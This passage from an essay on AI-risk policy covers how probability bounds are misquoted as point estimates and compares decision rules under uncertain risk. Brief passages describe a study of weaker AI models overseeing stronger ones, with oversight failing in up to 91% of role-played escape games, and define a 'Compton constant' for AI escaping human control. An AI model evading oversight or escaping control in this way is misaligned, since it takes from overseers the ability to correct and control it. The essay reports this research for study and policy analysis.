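Excessive caution also does harm. Amodei notes that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, partly because regulators assume that most candidates do not work and that many are unsafe. He argues that regulators should relax that assumption if AI makes new drugs safer and more effective.

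The same reasoning helps decide who should bear the burden of proof for AI. Suppose releasing a model brings 10 units of benefit and that, among models with inconclusive evidence, some are safe and the others each have an expected loss of 100 units. Blocking all of these models is better than releasing them all if more than 10% are dangerous. If the developer only has to wait a few months while testers gather better evidence, the delay might lose 1 unit of benefit, and a wait that identifies the dangerous models is worthwhile if more than 1% are dangerous. Developers should therefore bear the burden more often when a decision is temporary and testing can resolve the doubt. A permanent ban is harder to justify this way.

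Putting the burden of proof on developers also requires someone who can judge their arguments. The Institute for Security and Technology found that most of what OpenAI's proposed system would need did not yet exist, including the institutions that would assess models. Without them, a developer might meet the burden with a persuasive document. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested shared limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, until researchers can understand and monitor AI better. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) warns that developers could game such a limit too, but judges that it would be harder to game than a requirement to argue convincingly for safety.

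A measurable limit would spare officials from estimating the probability of a catastrophe each time a company wanted to train a model. They would still have to decide where to set the limit, and a model just below it could be dangerous.

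## How bounds come to be repeated as estimates

Warnings and risk reports usually reach officials and voters through other people's summaries. If someone shortens "at least 10%" to "10%", a lower bound becomes a point estimate, and readers may draw the wrong conclusion about which policies it supports. Upper bounds can become estimates in the same way, and so can limits on how much risk a person will accept.

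### One statement and its retellings

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, quotes the reply's central sentence: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

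This is a lower bound on the chance that AI kills everyone by about September 2036. Hubinger offered it as a personal opinion, with no upper bound and no calculation. It is compatible with a best guess of 11% or 60%.

Several news organisations kept the bound. CBS News (*Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*) and Tom's Hardware (*More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*) put it in their headlines, and Fortune (2026) wrote out the symbol as "greater than 10 percent". The two headlines still changed the claim slightly, because Hubinger used "could" in one sentence and the percentage in the next, and the headlines combined them. Read literally, they give the chance that AI will be able to kill everyone, and an AI with that ability might never use it.

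Other retellings changed more. SFist, a San Francisco news site, ran Maxwell's article under a headline that gave the chance as 10%. Shendruk (2026) quoted Hubinger correctly in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, an article in the newsletter Not-Ship, but then called the figure "one in ten" and soon afterwards changed the date to 2030. In PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), a reporter gave the figure as more than 10%, but the presenter called it "roughly 10 percent" later in the same seven-minute interview.

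| Version | Chance that AI kills everyone | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's post | More than 10% | Ten years |
| Headline of Maxwell's article | 10% | Ten years |
| Opening sentence of Maxwell's article | 10%, without proper safeguards | "In the future" |
| Shendruk | One in ten, then more than 10% | By 2030 |
| Presenter on PBS News Hour | Roughly 10% | None given |
| Axios | Above zero | Ten years |

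Dropping "more than" matters only for some policies. If a safeguard is worth adopting at any risk above 2%, both "10%" and "more than 10%" justify it. If a halt is worth adopting only at a risk above 20%, a best guess of 10% counts against it, while Hubinger's statement leaves the question open. Hubinger's wording would justify a policy with a threshold of 9%, but "roughly 10%" makes the case for it weaker.

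The phrase "without proper safeguards" makes the probability conditional, but Hubinger attached no such condition. Because an overall forecast already allows for safeguards people may adopt, an overall risk above 10% would mean a higher risk without them.

Moving the date earlier makes the claim much stronger. If the risk were spread evenly over time, a 10% chance in ten years would mean about 1% a year, and about 4.4% by the end of 2030. A 10% chance by the end of 2030 would require a yearly risk of about 2.4%, or about 22% over ten years. The true risk before 2030 might be lower still, since Hubinger considers current models low-risk and worries about more capable ones. The date may come from Coxon, whose "end of the decade" means 2030, but Coxon gave no probability.

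On PBS, the presenter also seems to have credited the figure to Coxon. The reporter had already made one researcher's opinion sound like a shared finding by paraphrasing Hubinger's "I personally think" as "we think".

Axios reported that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of extinction. This is true, but it is no stronger than "we cannot rule it out", so it cannot justify a costly policy.

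### Tables of p(doom)

Journalists often collect such statements in a table with a single column for p(doom). Shendruk lists Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at above 0%, Dario Amodei at 10% to 25%, Elon Musk at 10% to 30%, the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks at above 80%, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky at above 95%. Altman's entry is consistent with any probability from one in a billion to near certainty, though it looks like the lowest of the five. The average is 39% using the low end of every entry and 71% using the high end.

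The figures also describe different outcomes. Shendruk defines p(doom) as the chance that AI causes human extinction. But in an interview quoted in a Gresham College lecture (2023), Amodei gave 10% to 25% as the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilisation", whether because of a model or because of people. He added that any number he gave would "fluctuate all the time". Civilisation could collapse without everyone dying, so Amodei's chance of extinction may be much lower. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) lists him at about 10% to 20% for a third outcome, AI escaping human control.

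### Compton's three in a million

In 1942, physicists working on the first atomic bomb wondered whether its heat might start a nuclear reaction in the nitrogen in the air and burn up the atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer raised the concern with his superior, Arthur Compton, who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago.

Compton described the episode to the novelist Pearl Buck, who published an article about it in 1959. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints her account that Compton would not have gone ahead if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had proved to be "more than approximately three in one million". Buck added that the calculated figure was slightly lower, so the project continued.

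Three in a million was therefore the most risk that Compton would accept. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, it corresponds to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. A limit like this depends on what a person thinks is at stake, and no physics calculation could confirm or refute it. (Compton may not have held it firmly. In the same article he said that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run the chance of ending mankind, which taken literally allows no risk at all.)

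Later writers repeated the figure as if it were the risk itself. In 1975, Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, cited it in a letter to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* warning that a nuclear explosion might ignite the air and the oceans. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work on the bomb, replied that there had never been any such probability, because ignition was "simply impossible". He had taken the question seriously, however. In an earlier article for the same magazine, he called the public's concern "very well taken" and said that it needed detailed examination (Bethe, 1946).

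That examination produced a safety margin but no probability. In a 1946 report, three of the project's scientists calculated that burning air would lose more energy through radiation than it gained from nuclear reactions, however hot it became. At the most dangerous temperatures, the losses were about 1.6 times the gains. To turn this margin into a probability, someone would have to estimate the chance that the calculation was wrong by that much. Kent notes that the three scientists acknowledged a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in a more complicated way than they had analysed, but gave no basis for putting a number on it.

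Bethe explained the figure in two ways. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* reports that Bethe told Dudley that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 2000, Bethe suggested to Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure, since Compton never corrected Buck's article. Bethe also told Horgan that Compton had not seen the calculations. If so, Compton could have had a limit in mind without a reliable estimate to compare it with.

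Retellings have changed the number as well as its meaning. Horgan and the Guardian article *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) both give it as one in three million, a ninth of Buck's figure. Engels and colleagues call the story apocryphal and give three in 100,000, ten times Buck's figure. Nautilus kept Buck's number and its role as a condition for going ahead.

Engels and colleagues, who include the physicist Max Tegmark, also coined the term "Compton constant" for the probability that superintelligent AI will escape human control. Tegmark told The Guardian that companies building such systems should calculate it, and that if several companies agreed on its value, this would create the political will for global safety rules.

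Tegmark also said he had found a 90% probability that highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. The paper's results are much narrower and concern games in which a weaker AI model tries to oversee a stronger one. For one fixed gap in ability, the estimated chance that oversight fails ranges from 48% in a debate to 91% in a role-played escape. Engels and colleagues call the games relatively simple, and expect the method to estimate the real risk only when researchers apply it to more realistic settings.

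Even with a reliable Compton constant, deciding whether to go ahead would require a limit like the one in Buck's article, which the proposal does not set. The constant also covers only one attempt to control such a system. If a new attempt begins every year and each has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that people are still in control falls below half after seven years.

### Upper bounds on cancer risk

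In the 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) judged whether chemicals caused cancer largely from experiments that exposed animals to very high doses. It fitted a curve to the results, took a 95% upper confidence limit on the risk per unit of dose, and multiplied that limit by the dose people received. In its 1986 guidelines, the EPA called the result a plausible upper limit and warned that the true risk might be as low as zero.

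Suppose this method gives a lifetime risk of one in 100,000 for each of a million people. The chemical will probably cause at most ten cancers. But people can easily report this as ten expected cancers and credit a ban with preventing all ten.

In *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser criticized the use of such figures, partly because cautious assumptions compound. Suppose a risk is the product of four independent quantities, each following the same bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and an analyst gives each a value it has a 5% chance of exceeding. The true risk then has a one in 2,000 chance of exceeding the analyst's result, so the result is far more cautious than a 95% limit.

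Nichols and Zeckhauser also argued that upper bounds distort priorities. Suppose a well-studied chemical is expected to kill 10 people a year, with an upper bound of 12, and a poorly studied one is expected to kill 1, with an upper bound of 50. An agency that can control only one and goes by the upper bounds will choose the poorly studied one. On average, nine more people will die each year than if it had used the expected values, as they recommended.

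Adam Finkel replied in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989) that the critics had not shown the EPA's figures to be too high. Some of the agency's assumptions might make them too low, for example by ignoring how much people differ in their sensitivity to chemicals. Finkel pointed out that when a risk is very uncertain, its expected value can be far above the median. For example, if the median is one in a million, the 95% bound is 27 in a million, and the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, then the mean is about 7 in a million. The bound is then 27 times the median but less than four times the mean.

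Finkel's argument makes the misreading less serious, but ranking chemicals by their upper bounds is still unreliable, because the gap between the bound and the mean differs from one chemical to another. An agency that publishes only upper bounds leaves out the numbers it needs to set priorities.

Treating an upper bound as the true value is the right way to decide whether an activity is safe enough to approve, as Kent did with the collider bounds. But it is a mistake to use the same figure to estimate how many lives a ban would save, or to compare one danger with another.

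### How people read "at least" and "at most"

Readers can misunderstand a bound even when journalists repeat it accurately. The psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen explains in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (2022) that a forecast of "at least 1.5 degrees" of warming could literally mean any higher temperature, but that the rules of conversation lead listeners to expect a value close to the bound, such as 1.7 degrees. A speaker who expected much more warming would normally have named a higher figure.

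The lower bound in a bounding argument can be far below the speaker's own estimate, because someone who wants people with very different opinions to accept a policy has a reason to choose the lowest figure that justifies it. A campaigner who thinks the risk is 40% might therefore say "at least 1%". Listeners might conclude that the campaigner thinks it is about 2%, because in everyday conversation it is reasonable to assume that a stated minimum is close to the speaker's estimate.

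Whether a bound is upper or lower also affects how people interpret it. Hohle and Teigen's *More than 50% or Less than 70% Chance* (2018) reports three experiments on how people understand climate forecasts with a single bound. According to the summary in the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, "more than" drew attention to the possibility that the event would happen, and "less than" to the possibility that it would not. A 15% risk can truthfully be described as "more than 10%", which sounds like a warning, or as "less than 20%", which sounds reassuring.

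People can also read a plain number as a lower bound. In three experiments on forecasts of how many people would live or die, participants' answers suggested that they took a number to mean "at least" that many. In two of the experiments, people who were better with numbers were more likely to do this, so it is probably a normal feature of language and not a mistake. Some readers of SFist's headline may therefore have understood "10%" as "at least 10%" anyway.

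Seeing a number can also influence people's own estimates, an effect called anchoring. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Scott Plous found in *Thinking the Unthinkable* (1989) that anchors also shift estimates of the chance of nuclear war.

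True bounds can also act as anchors. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated 13 psychology studies with over 6,000 people for *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014). They told some participants that the distance from San Francisco to New York is more than 1,500 miles, and others that it is less than 6,000 miles. Both statements are true, but people who read the larger number gave much higher estimates. A campaigner who says "even if the risk were only 1%" might similarly lower the estimates of listeners who would otherwise have guessed 10%.

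### Should experts state such numbers at all?

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) calls Hubinger's statement "wildly irresponsible". When the head of alignment science at an AI company gives a probability, most people assume that it is based on expertise and evidence. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Gold finds no such basis for the number. He contrasts extinction by AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when epidemiologists could study infected populations and earlier outbreaks. He wants people at AI companies to explain, without giving numbers, how things could go wrong.

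Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, agrees that such numbers mislead, because most probabilities the public sees, such as rain forecasts and the odds of surviving surgery, come from an established procedure. A client whose financial adviser put the chance of ruin at 0.05% would be angry to learn that the adviser had guessed. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) likewise notes that 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI lab, but to the public it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe before takeoff.

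Valentine is less sure of the remedy, because every alternative has a cost:

- Researchers can explain that no good model exists before giving their number, but the explanation rarely survives quotation.
- They can say "small but serious chance", which loses the estimate.
- They can quote the median from a survey, which is accurate but is not their own opinion.
- They can refuse to give a number, which tells listeners very little.

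Gold's proposal has the same drawback as "small but serious chance", because listeners cannot compare words with a break-even probability. The appeal to expertise also remains without the number, since people would still take a safety researcher's warning more seriously than a stranger's. Gold is right that a bare percentage hides how weak its basis is, but a speaker can fix that by stating the basis.

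Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, suggests that forecasts can start a conversation, attract attention or build a reputation, as well as inform decisions. Even an accurate forecast may be of little use. Harford describes planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not consider that laptops and game consoles might meet it. Similarly, a perfect estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe would not show which safeguards could prevent one.

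Harford sees more promise in forecasts of smaller disasters, which people can check. He describes a project in which AI forecasters predict losses on many scales. They put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. (Anyone who repeats these figures without "less than" will turn them into estimates too.)

Hubinger's post did not name any policy that a risk above 10% would justify, a weakness that Harford's question exposes and that better evidence would not have fixed. Readers had no break-even probability to compare with the 10% figure, so they argued about the figure instead.

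### Wording that resists misreading

Any wording can be misquoted. Hubinger's sentence had only ten words, and various retellings still left out the bound, the period and the fact that it was a personal opinion. But a speaker can make such mistakes less likely by stating what kind of bound the number is, what it is based on, what period it covers and which decision it is meant to inform. The examples in the table use invented figures.

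| Kind of figure | Easy to misread | Harder to misread |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | "The risk is >10% within the next decade." | "In my judgment, which is not a calculation, there is at least a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by 2036, and it could be much higher. Mandatory testing would be worth its cost at 1%." |
| Upper bound | "The failure rate is below 1%." | "The system passed 300 realistic tests, so we are 95% confident that it fails less than once in 100 uses this year. It may never fail. We would release it at any rate below 2%." |
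| Supposed bound | "Even a 1% risk is too high." | "I am not claiming that the risk this decade is 1%. But if it were, licensing would be worth its cost." |
| Limit on acceptable risk | "The chance must be below three in a million." | "We will cancel the test if the risk is above three in a million. Nobody has calculated the risk yet." |

Some of the wording guards against particular errors. Journalists are less likely to drop "at least" than a ">" sign, and stating "by 2036" avoids confusion with "by 2030". Adding "it could be much higher" makes clear that the speaker's best guess may not be close to the bound.

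Speakers who can defend both a lower and an upper bound should usually give both. Teigen cites a study in which people trusted worst-case climate predictions less than complete ranges, though participants also saw a most likely value. But in experiments described in the European Food Safety Authority's guidance, participants found a range more useful for decisions when the probability was high and a single figure more useful when it was low. The researchers could not explain why.

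Naming the decision gives the most protection, because it shows how far the figure can be misread without changing the conclusion. If mandatory testing is worth its cost at a risk of 1%, someone who reads "10%" or "roughly 10%" instead of "at least 10%" will still reach the right conclusion. If the policy breaks even at 9%, the same change in wording could reverse the decision.

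## Decision rules for a range of probabilities

A lower or upper bound cannot settle a decision if the evidence allows probabilities on both sides of break-even. In the earlier example of four policies, testing is best at a risk between 0.05% and 0.475%, licensing between 0.475% and 3%, and a long halt above 3%. If the government knows only that the risk is between 0.1% and 5%, any of these three policies could be best.

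The table gives each policy's expected loss at the two ends of that range, counting both the policy's cost and the risk that remains.

| Policy | Expected loss if risk is 0.1% | Expected loss if risk is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| A: no action | 10 | 500 |
| B: testing and reporting duties | 9.5 | 450.5 |
| C: licensing | 17 | 360 |
| D: a long halt | 104 | 300 |

Decision theorists have devised rules for choosing without a single agreed probability. On these figures, one rule supports testing, another licensing and a third the halt, so people who accept the same range and costs can still disagree about what to do.

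### A set of probabilities in place of one number

The government could avoid the problem by using the middle of the range, 2.55%, which favours licensing. But the evidence may give no reason to prefer the middle to any other value. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines a stranger who pulls three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How likely is the next object to be toothpaste? Nobody has statistics on such bags, and an exact answer like 54% seems arbitrary. Many philosophers conclude that a person with this evidence should have a range, such as 10% to 80%, and that more thought or computing power would not narrow it. (Adam Elga, also a philosopher, goes on to argue against them.)

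Someone who accepts the range but always acts on its midpoint is again using an exact number. With a range of 10% to 80%, they would have to value a ticket that pays $100 for toothpaste at exactly $45. Their decision can also depend on how they spread their uncertainty across the range. Suppose the AI risk is between 0.1% and 8%. If every percentage is equally likely, the average is 4.05%, which favours the halt, but if every order of magnitude is equally likely, the average is about 1.8%, which favours licensing. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls the assumption of equal likelihood "essentially arbitrary".

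Many people treat unknown odds differently from known ones. In a problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but also on "not red" than on "not blue". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the opposite. A range of probabilities can fit both, because the chance of red is one in three while the chance of blue is anywhere from zero to two in three, and people who dislike unknown odds choose the bets whose odds they know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some experiments found this pattern less often than researchers usually assume.

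A range of probabilities can be hard to update on evidence. The standard method updates each probability in the range separately. Someone who starts with a range of 0% to 100% then keeps that range whatever they observe, because the probabilities of 0% and 100% never change and the others still fill the gap between them. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2016) proposes weighting each probability by how well it predicted what happened. For example, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought AI's gold-medal result at the mathematics Olympiad about 27% as likely as the experts did, so on that question alone their opinions would get about 27% of the experts' weight. A fair weighting would use the whole record, on which the two groups did about equally well.

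### Four rules and their answers

Let E(f, p) be the expected loss from policy f if the risk is p. Then the rules are:

| Rule | Formula | Result for the four policies |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Prefer f to g if E(f, p) < E(g, p) for every p in the range | Testing beats no action; nothing else follows |
| Maximin expected utility | Choose the f with the smallest value of max E(f, p) over the range | The halt |
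| Minimax regret | Choose the f with the smallest value of max [E(f, p) − min E(g, p)], where the minimum is over all policies g | Licensing |
| E-admissibility | Keep f if, for at least one p in the range, E(f, p) ≤ E(g, p) for every g | Testing, licensing and the halt all remain |

Each policy's expected loss rises in a straight line with p, so we need to check only the two ends of the range. Testing has a lower expected loss than no action at both ends, and therefore everywhere between them. Licensing and the halt are worse than no action at 0.1%, so neither satisfies unanimity.

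Maximin looks at each policy's largest expected loss, which is always at 5%, and chooses the smallest of the four, the halt's 300 units. (The rule's name refers to utility, a measure of how good an outcome is, so minimising the largest loss is the same as maximising the smallest utility.)

Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, compares each policy with the best one available at the same probability. Testing is best at 0.1% and the halt is best at 5%.

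| Policy | Regret if risk is 0.1% | Regret if risk is 5% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no action | 0.5 | 200 | 200 |
| B: testing and reporting duties | 0 | 150.5 | 150.5 |
| C: licensing | 7.5 | 60 | 60 |
| D: a long halt | 94.5 | 0 | 94.5 |

Licensing is preferable because it is never much worse than the best option. Testing would be a serious mistake if the risk turned out to be 5%, as would the halt if the risk turned out to be 0.1%.

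E-admissibility comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi, who thought that a person with unresolved doubts should regard several rankings of the options as permissible. The rule keeps every policy that is best at some probability in the range and removes the rest. Levi applied it first, followed by further tests that depend on the decision maker's values.

In this example E-admissibility removes the same policy as unanimity, but it would remove more if the options included a shorter halt that costs 60 units and removes 45% of the risk. Licensing is better than the shorter halt if the risk is below about 3.3%, and the long halt is better if it is above about 2.7%, so at least one of them is better at every probability. E-admissibility therefore rules out the shorter halt. Unanimity does not, because no single policy is better throughout the range. The shorter halt is also the minimax-regret choice,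 since its largest regret is only 56 units. Someone who wants to avoid a big mistake may reasonably pick a compromise that nobody with a point estimate of the risk would choose.

### Bounding arguments and the status quo

A bounding argument is the unanimity rule applied to a pair of policies. "Testing is worth its cost at any risk above 0.05%" persuades everyone who accepts the range of 0.1% to 5%, whichever value they favour and however much they fear the worst case. The unanimity rule requires readers to accept less than any other rule in the table does. Maximin and minimax regret each require an attitude to uncertainty that a reasonable person might not share. But unanimity also settles the fewest choices, and here it doesn't determine whether the government should choose testing, licensing or the halt.

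*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2009) describes unanimity as the rule for choices that a policymaker can convince others are right. For other choices, it requires only that nobody can convince the policymaker that the choice is wrong. The paper compares the first standard to a criminal court, which convicts only on proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the second to a civil court, which has to rule for one side or the other.

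The economist Truman Bewley proposed keeping the status quo when unanimity gives no answer. In his *Knightian Decision Theory*, a decision maker accepts an alternative only if it is better than the existing arrangement at every probability in the range. On the same evidence, a government with no AI policy would adopt testing and go no further, one with licensing would keep it, and one that had already imposed a halt would keep the halt. Bewley's rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a change, which favours developers before a law passes and regulators afterwards.

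It also gives a lot of power to the person with the most extreme credible opinion. If the government decides it must take an estimate of 0.04% seriously, testing no longer beats inaction at every probability in the range, and a government that has no policy would continue without one.

### Maximin and the choice of a worst case

Maximin gives similar power to whoever sets the top of the range. If the government lowers the top from 5% to 2%, licensing has the smallest worst-case loss, at 150 units compared with 180 for the halt. Lowering the bottom from 0.1% to zero changes nothing. An advocate of a halt therefore only needs one high estimate to be accepted as credible, even if most other estimates are much lower.

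Opponents of the halt can also argue from a worst case. If the halt might cause an equally large catastrophe, with a probability of up to 2%, its worst expected loss rises from 300 to 500 units, and maximin switches to licensing. Any upper limit above 0.6% on that probability would be enough to cause the switch. The choice under maximin therefore depends on which worst cases people have thought to list, and on whose list the government uses.

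Economists have long doubted the rule. Harsanyi (1975) writes in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* that maximin was the prevailing approach to decisions under uncertainty from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s, until people realised that it often recommends "wholly unacceptable practical decisions". Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the version for sets of probabilities a formal basis in 1989, but they acknowledge in a later paper with Maccheroni and Marinacci how extreme it can be. For example, when nothing is known about the probabilities, maximin prefers getting nothing for certain to an option that brings a tiny loss in one situation and a gain in every other.

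Gilboa and colleagues show what a person has to assume to get from unanimity to maximin. The main assumption is that whenever unanimity fails to favour an uncertain option over one with known odds, the person chooses the one with known odds. They present this as one of several possible assumptions. A policymaker could instead apply maximin to only part of the range, or pick one probability from the range and act on it.

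Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general because it is likely to reduce well-being, but finds it attractive under four conditions. In two of them, the worst case is bad enough, or likely enough, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis might also support eliminating it, so maximin may add nothing. The other two are fat tails, which Weitzman's result on climate change also depends on, and uncertainty so deep that nobody can assign probabilities.

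The case for maximin under deep uncertainty draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who thought the rule suitable when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the alternatives. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrated this with a choice between one option that leads to either $100 or being shot and another that leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people with no idea of the odds would give up the chance of an extra $50 to avoid the risk of being shot.

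In his 2024 essay, Sunstein objects that real policies rarely meet the second condition. Eliminating the worst cases of AI would also give up large gains in money, health and safety. A society that followed maximin for every hazard with an unknown chance of catastrophe might spend everything on the first few and have nothing left for a terrible but not catastrophic hazard with a 90% chance of happening. He therefore proposes that regulators compare how much a precaution would improve the worst case with how much it would give up. They can often estimate both, even without probabilities.

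The long halt does poorly on that test. It costs 60 units less than licensing if the risk is 5%, but 87 units more if the risk is 0.1%. Sunstein's defence is also strongest when probabilities are completely unknown, and we know a good deal if we can put the risk between 0.1% and 5%. When a probability is uncertain but bounded, he recommends break-even analysis where it gives an answer.

Tokson defends maximin with fewer qualifications. He defines it as choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome, and argues that it suits AI because AI's future is uncertain and many experts see a substantial risk of catastrophe. Taken literally, this rule would defeat his argument by favouring doing nothing. None of the four policies removes the whole risk, so the worst outcome under each is a loss of 10,000 units plus the policy's cost, and doing nothing costs the least. To favour a law that only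 makes catastrophe less likely, Tokson needs the version of maximin that compares expected losses, and that version requires an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

With a limit of 5%, it would recommend the halt, which is much stronger than anything Tokson proposes. His example of a good first step is SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. If such requirements resemble the testing duties in the example, unanimity is enough to justify them, so a sceptic about maximin has no reason to object.

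### How an unwanted option can change the choice

Minimax regret uses both ends of the range, so the result doesn't depend on a single worst case. But a policy's regret depends on which other policies the government could have chosen. Suppose someone proposes a permanent ban that costs 250 units and removes the whole risk. At a probability of 5%, the ban becomes the best policy, so the regret of every other policy at that probability rises by 50 units.

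| Policy | Largest regret without the ban on the list | Largest regret with the ban on the list |
|---|---|---|
| A: no action | 200 | 250 |
| B: testing and reporting duties | 150.5 | 200.5 |
| C: licensing | 60 | 110 |
| D: a long halt | 94.5 | 94.5 |
| E: a permanent ban | – | 240.5 |

The rule now selects the halt. Adding the ban to the list has reversed the choice between licensing and the halt, even though neither policy has changed and the government doesn't want the ban. Campaigners for a halt could exploit this by getting a more drastic proposal onto the agenda. A proposal that is worse than some other policy at every probability would not help them, because regret is measured against the best policy at each probability, and that proposal would never be the best.

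Many decision theorists regard such reversals as irrational. Under a principle named after the statistician Herman Chernoff, an option that is a good choice from a long list should still be a good choice from a shorter list that includes it. *Decisions Under Ignorance*, a University of Washington problem set, includes an exercise in constructing a case where minimax regret breaks this principle. Removing the ban creates such a case, because minimax regret chooses the halt from all five policies but rejects it when only the other four are available.

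The government must also decide whether to count options that it no longer has. Halpern and Leung point out that people sometimes do this, for example when they compare a new job with the career they could have started years ago. They show that counting lost options can keep a person from repeatedly planning to start a task tomorrow and then putting it off again. If a ban was possible three years ago but no longer is, a government that still counts it would choose the halt, while one that doesn't would choose licensing.

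The result can also depend on what "best available" means. The table compares each policy with the one that would have been best if the government had known the probability. Halpern and Leung's formula for a set of probabilities compares it with the one that would have been best if the government had known what was going to happen. If the ban is left out and each stricter policy prevents every catastrophe that a milder one would, the largest expected regret under their formula is about 158 units for licensing and 100 for the halt, so minimax regret favours the halt. Perfect hindsight raises every policy's regret most when the risk is high, so the top of the range counts for more. Anyone who cites minimax regret in favour of a policy should therefore state which policies they compared and what kind of hindsight they assumed.

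### Elga's two bets

Elga's objection is to using a range at all. Suppose someone thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is between 10% and 80%, cares only about money, and knows that two bets are coming, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Bet A is worth taking if the chance of rain is below 60%, and bet B if it is above 40%. The person's range extends below 40% and above 60%, so a permissive rule such as E-admissibility lets them refuse each bet. But refusing both is foolish, because taking both wins $5 whatever the weather. A person with an exact probability would never refuse both, since at least one is worth taking at any probability.

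Elga considers several ways to rule out the double refusal. People could narrow their range to fit what they have just done, so that refusing bet A commits them to a chance of rain of at least 60%. But then a person could become confident of rain just by putting on a raincoat. They could instead plan to accept bet B after refusing bet A, or judge the two refusals as a sequence. Elga replies that once bet A is gone, bet B offers the same money at the same odds as it would if bet A had never been offered, so the earlier refusal should not matter. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational person has an exact probability for everything.

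The argument is still in use. *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, a July 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post sharing Elga's paper, uses the paper's conclusion to dismiss the worry that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any action to another. That worry depends on ranges so wide that the probabilities in them never all favor one action over another.

Chandler (2014), in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, and the philosophers Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich pointed out that some rules for ranges do forbid refusing both bets. Maximin forbids it if the person thinks ahead. They can foresee that they would take bet B after taking bet A, to lock in the $5, but would refuse bet B after refusing bet A, so they take both. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepted that the objection doesn't apply to maximin, but noted that maximin sometimes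 requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. That would be awkward for governments trying to learn how dangerous AI is.

Other philosophers defend the permissive rules. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele argue that allowing the double refusal does not make a rule defective, because the rule does not require it. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that trouble with choices would not show that ranges describe belief badly. If it did, the same argument would prove that any two goods can be compared, which seems too strong.

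Even if Elga's conclusion were right, governments would still face the problem, because Elga allows that two rational people with the same evidence might have different exact probabilities. A parliament whose members each have an exact probability, ranging from 0.1% to 5%, still has to choose a policy, and it can still make the mistake that the two bets illustrate.

Suppose the parliament votes separately on two laws and passes only those that are beneficial at every probability in the range. The first is a safeguard that costs 60 units and removes 30% of the AI risk. Its net benefit is −57 units if the risk is 0.1% and 90 if it is 5%, so it fails. The second speeds up the use of AI in hospitals, which brings 70 units of benefit but adds 25% to the original risk. Its net benefit is 67.5 units at 0.1% and −55 at 5%, so it fails too. Together, the two laws would cut the original risk by 5%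 and bring a net 10 units of other benefits, for a total of 10.5 units at 0.1% and 35 at 5%. Every member should prefer passing both laws to passing neither, but the parliament will pass them only if it votes on them as a package.

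## Testing policies across many possible futures

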